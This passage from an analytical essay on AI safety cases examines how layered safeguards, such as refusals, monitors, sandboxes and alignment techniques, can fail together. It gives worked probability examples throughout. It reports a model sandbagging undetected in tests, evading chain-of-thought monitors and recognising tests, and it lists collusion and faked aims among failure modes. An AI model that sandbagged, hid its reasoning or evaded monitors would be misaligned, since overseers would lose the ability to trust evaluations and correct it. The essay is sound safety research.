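|---|---|---|
| Tests show that the model lacks the ability | All | Diverse from the rest |
| The model refuses harmful requests, and the developer limits who can use it | Attacks by users | Partitions the claim with the line below |
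| Evidence shows that the model's aims are acceptable | Attacks that the model starts itself | Partitions the claim with the line above |
| A monitor detects an attack and staff stop it | All, if every step works | Diverse from the rest, but cumulative inside |

OpenAI reports progress on both of the middle lines for Astra. It says the model is harder to "jailbreak" (use a prompt to get round its refusals) than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. The first result concerns misuse and the second concerns the model's own conduct, so neither can make up for a mistake in the other.

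Suppose that users account for 60% of the risk and the model for 40%, and that assessors have 90% confidence in the safeguards against misuse and 95% in the model's aims. Their confidence in the whole claim is the weighted average, 92%. If they mistook these two arguments for independent diverse subcases and multiplied the doubts of 10% and 5%, they would get 99.5% confidence. That would understate the doubt by a factor of 16, at 0.5% instead of 8%.

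Monitoring works only if every step in it works. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes an internal system in which classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which escalate likely violations to staff. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If each of these three steps works 90% of the time once the previous one has worked, the whole system works only 73% of the time.

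Barrett and colleagues' example of taking a dangerous AI function out of service, in which overall confidence was about 22%, has the same structure. Confidence in detection was 48%, so overall confidence could not exceed 48% even if staff were certain to complete the later steps in time. A second monitor that was equally good and failed independently would raise the chance of detection to 73% and the chance that the whole response works to about 33%. A second argument that the existing monitor works would not raise these chances in the same way.

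Barrett and colleagues also studied a fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse, in which the claim depended on all seven components. To be 95% confident in the claim, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component, since seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%. They doubt that developers can often achieve such high confidence, especially where a component depends on predictions, but suggest that several diverse arguments for one claim might help.

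By the formulas given earlier, if two independent subcases supported each of the seven components, each subcase would need only about 92% confidence. With a correlation of 0.1 between the two, each would need about 95%. If both relied on an assumption with more than a 0.7% chance of being false, no amount of evidence for either subcase would be enough.

Dependence between the seven components themselves has the opposite effect. If one possible mistake accounted for all the doubt about each component, the doubt in the claim would be 0.7% instead of 4.9%. An assessor therefore has to know how the subcases relate to tell whether a shared cause raises or lowers the doubt in the claim.

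### Whether tests reveal what a model can do and will do

A test shows that a model lacks an ability only if the model performed as well as it could. Deliberate underperformance is known as sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without detection in adversarial tests where OpenAI largely told the model to evade monitoring. When this happens, the ability tests and the monitoring fail together, because the monitor misses the behaviour that invalidates the tests. OpenAI's other evaluations suggest that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions.

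Evidence about containment also assumes that models do not hold back during tests. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), the company runs models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and tests them by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. If those models held back, the sandbox would look more secure than it is. Using the running example's figures, suppose that ability tests leave 5% doubt and containment tests leave 10%. If 2 percentage points of each come from the possibility that models hold back, the joint doubt is about 2.2%, compared with 0.5% if the two were independent. This is the same result as when both software teams relied on the compiler.

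*Toward Safety Cases for AI Scheming*, from 2024, sketches a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers don't share. Evaluators would test whether the model can scheme, whether it can cause serious harm, and whether it can get around the safeguards. In principle these are diverse subcases, since a model that lacked any one of these abilities would be much less dangerous. But a model that could scheme well would have a reason to underperform on all three tests, so the subcases may not be independent. The paper's introduction acknowledges that the sketch lacks details that a strong case would need.

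Tests also have to resemble real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had shown new kinds of failure during limited internal use that the evaluations before deployment had not captured. One plausible reason is that a model that works for longer has more chances to do something unwanted.

Rare problems can also escape tests, as Joshua Clymer points out in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*. Suppose that a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks. A suite of 10,000 tests has about a 90% chance of missing this, and two such suites from separate teams have about an 82% chance of both missing it. Over ten million tasks in deployment, the model would do it about 100 times. Even if the two teams share no tools or staff, both can miss the problem for the same reason, which is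 that neither ran enough tests.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. This would affect ability tests, refusal tests and most evidence about the model's aims at once. In its September 2026 guidelines for safety cases, OpenAI asks developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested and to set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

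Monitoring real use relies less on this assumption because it observes the model outside the tests, which is probably the best reason to count it as a separate subcase. But developers usually estimate how much a monitor would catch by running it on staged misbehaviour, so their confidence in it still depends partly on tests.

### Written reasoning and AI graders

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can read the chain of thought for signs of bad intentions, provided that it reflects what actually drives the model.

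This has become less safe to assume. The technical document OpenAI released with Astra warns that models of this class could evade monitors of their reasoning under adversarial conditions. According to The Stack, the document reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the reasoning, compared with earlier models. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, which quotes the same document, says the decrease appeared in OpenAI's standard evaluations. Forkast reports that a measure of how far a model can control its own chain of thought rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

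OpenAI has not seen Astra hide messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and thinks that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The experts whom Fortune (2026) interviewed about Astra's new architecture worried less about the model itself than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would go further, until nobody could read how a model reached its decisions.

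A less readable chain of thought can also weaken evidence that seems independent of it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI counts this as evidence of better alignment, meaning behaviour closer to what the developers intend. But if the flags came from a monitor that relies partly on written reasoning, the difference could instead arise because the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. For example, a hypothetical monitor that caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's would raise half as many flags for Astra even if both models misbehaved equally often. Monitors that also examine a model's actions would be less affected, but an assessor should ask for the monitor's detection rate on each model before treating the flags as evidence about the models' aims.

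The classifiers in OpenAI's internal system are more promising as a separate source because they examine activity inside the model instead of its text. They would still work on a model that wrote nothing incriminating. But the investigators that receive their alarms read the available reasoning as well as the actions, so a misleading explanation could still deceive them.

AI models also do much of the checking. OpenAI's guidelines suggest using AI agents to clean up training data, and its monitoring uses automated investigators. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If all these checkers belong to the same family as the model they check, one blind spot could affect that model's training, monitoring and containment. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, which is a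 reason to take this possibility seriously.

Barrett and colleagues' own method provides a small example. They estimated how likely eight doubts about a safety case were to prove justified by questioning 50 copies of one language model, GPT-4o-mini, over several rounds. Across ten repetitions of the exercise, the results for each doubt had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points. The estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of the doubts, and 19% for the doubt that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning.

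Barrett and colleagues value this consistency because it makes the estimates reproducible, but it is weak evidence that they are accurate. A model that usually answered "about 70%" would be just as consistent. A comparison with a forecasting website is better evidence. On the questions the researchers selected, the method's probabilities matched outcomes more closely than the website's did. Still, 50 copies provide much less evidence than 50 experts would. If the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.39, like those of the nine different judges in the previous section, they would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent copies. The correlation is probably higher for copies of a single model.

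### Which training techniques fail under the same conditions

Developers may also use several techniques to give a model acceptable aims. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether such techniques would fail together. They considered seven techniques and seven "failure modes", conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to make a system safe. They argued from the existing literature and ran no experiments.

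Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies train models now. In training by human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training favours answers like those they rated highly. AI feedback replaces or supplements the human raters with a model that follows written principles. Weak-to-strong training uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model.

The others are further from current practice or work differently. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, and a stronger AI is then trained on the combined result. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

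Dung and Mai's table gives these results:

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The technique costs more than developers will pay | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| The model learns early in training to fake good aims | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
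| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many areas | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| The model extends what it learned to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

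AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six failure modes, and human feedback shares five of them. A developer who used all three would therefore have much less protection than three independent techniques would provide. Debate and representation engineering share only the last condition, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, though they know of no highly capable general system that has used debate.

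They illustrate the risk with ten techniques that each fail with a probability of 10%. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always coincide. Even partial overlap can remove most of the benefit of independence. If a single shared condition accounted for just 1 of the 10 percentage points, all ten would fail together about 1% of the time, a hundred million times as often as under independence.

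Two techniques that can fail under the same condition don't necessarily fail together. Suppose the condition has a 10% chance of arising, and each technique fails only under that condition, and then half the time. Each technique then has a 5% chance of failing. If the two failures are unrelated once the condition arises, both techniques fail 2.5% of the time. That is ten times the 0.25% that independence would give, but half of what complete overlap would give. The table doesn't show which of these possibilities applies, and it gives an unlikely condition the same weight as a likely one.

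Some of the entries are also uncertain. Dung and Mai's table marks iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. The table also lists dangerous generalisation as a weakness of representation engineering, but their discussion of its weaknesses leaves this out. The omission matters because dangerous generalisation is the only condition that representation engineering shares with debate. They call the analysis highly exploratory and expect evidence to change it.

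They also leave out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which they consider promising because these differ so much from the techniques they studied. Their results therefore apply mostly to one row of the table at the start of this section, the evidence about a model's aims. A safety case that cites human feedback and AI feedback as two reasons to trust those aims should get little extra credit for the second.

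### What developers claim for their layers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as in its early stages. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, propose requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines call full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledge that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability.

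By November 2026, OpenAI described safety cases as one of the new processes it had introduced. It organises its protections in four layers, which it says "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". This is a much weaker claim than independence, because two layers could share half their failures and still satisfy it. The overview for Astra similarly calls alignment the "primary lever" and monitoring an "additional layer", but does not quantify what monitoring adds.

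Not giving a figure avoids the mistake of multiplying overlapping doubts as if they were independent. But OpenAI also says it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient at each stage, and that judgement must rest on some view of how the layers fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby's sideclaim would be a natural place to state this view, so that a reviewer could challenge it.

The importance of each layer also changes between training and release. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system matter more. A safety case for deployment therefore can't rely fully on a sandbox that protected the training run. Assessors have to count the layers that apply at deployment, and the sandbox may have been the layer that had the least in common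 with the others.

Several of OpenAI's guidelines would help to keep lines of support separate, whether or not that was their purpose. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines recommend that automated graders not see a model's chain of thought during training. A grader that could see it might reward reasoning that merely looks harmless. If a monitor then read the reasoning and found no problems, that result would partly reflect the training and would be weaker evidence of the model's aims. The guidelines also recommend storing records of AI agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter, so that investigators don't have to rely on records that an agent or a careless employee may have changed.

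OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training apply a similar principle to people. The Chinese financial journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a colleague who did not help write a safety case must look for weaknesses in it and write a dissenting report with their own assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders responsible for research, safety and science, any of whom can stop the training run.

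A dissenting report can catch poor reasoning, but its author works for the same company and may have no other test results to use. If the model held back in those tests, the team and the dissenter could both be wrong. The vetoes are a strict form of the "and" rule, since the run goes ahead only if every reviewer accepts it. But reviewers who read the same documents will tend to miss the same things.

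Barrett and colleagues go further and recommend giving outsiders the job of finding flaws. They compare this to a trial, where the prosecution and the defence each argue for one side and their biases partly cancel out. They also cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers not being strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe. Outside reviewers of AI models would be even more independent if they ran their own tests instead of reading the developer's results.

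### What layers add without independence

Layered safeguards are still useful when their failures overlap a good deal. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures have a correlation of 0.3, both fail 3.7% of the time. That is nearly four times the 1% expected if they were independent, but little more than a third of the 10% for one safeguard alone. Dung and Mai defend layered protection, arguing that no single technique is reliable enough when a failure could be catastrophic. They quote the International AI Safety Report of 2025, which concluded that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs.

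Layers can also do different jobs. OpenAI says that when one layer fails, the others may prevent the harm, limit its consequences or alert staff. An alert that comes too late to prevent one incident may still prevent the next. The long-running model misbehaved while its use was still limited and internal. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The company could benefit from this without knowing how its safeguards were correlated, as long as the failures were visible and mild enough to learn from.

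Training a model to remove the failures that a monitor detects makes the model safer, but it can also make the remaining layers less diverse. Suppose a model has 100 equally common kinds of failure, and a monitor detects 90 of them. If the developers train the model until those 90 disappear, it fails only a tenth as often. But the monitor detects none of the remaining failures, so it adds no protection against them.

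The developers could easily overlook this, because the monitor would have found 90% of all the failures that ever existed and would now be reporting almost no problems. A safety case might cite the model's improved behaviour and the monitor's record as two subcases, although the monitor's success produced the improvement. To find out what the monitor would still catch, the developers would have to test it on kinds of failure that were not used in the training.
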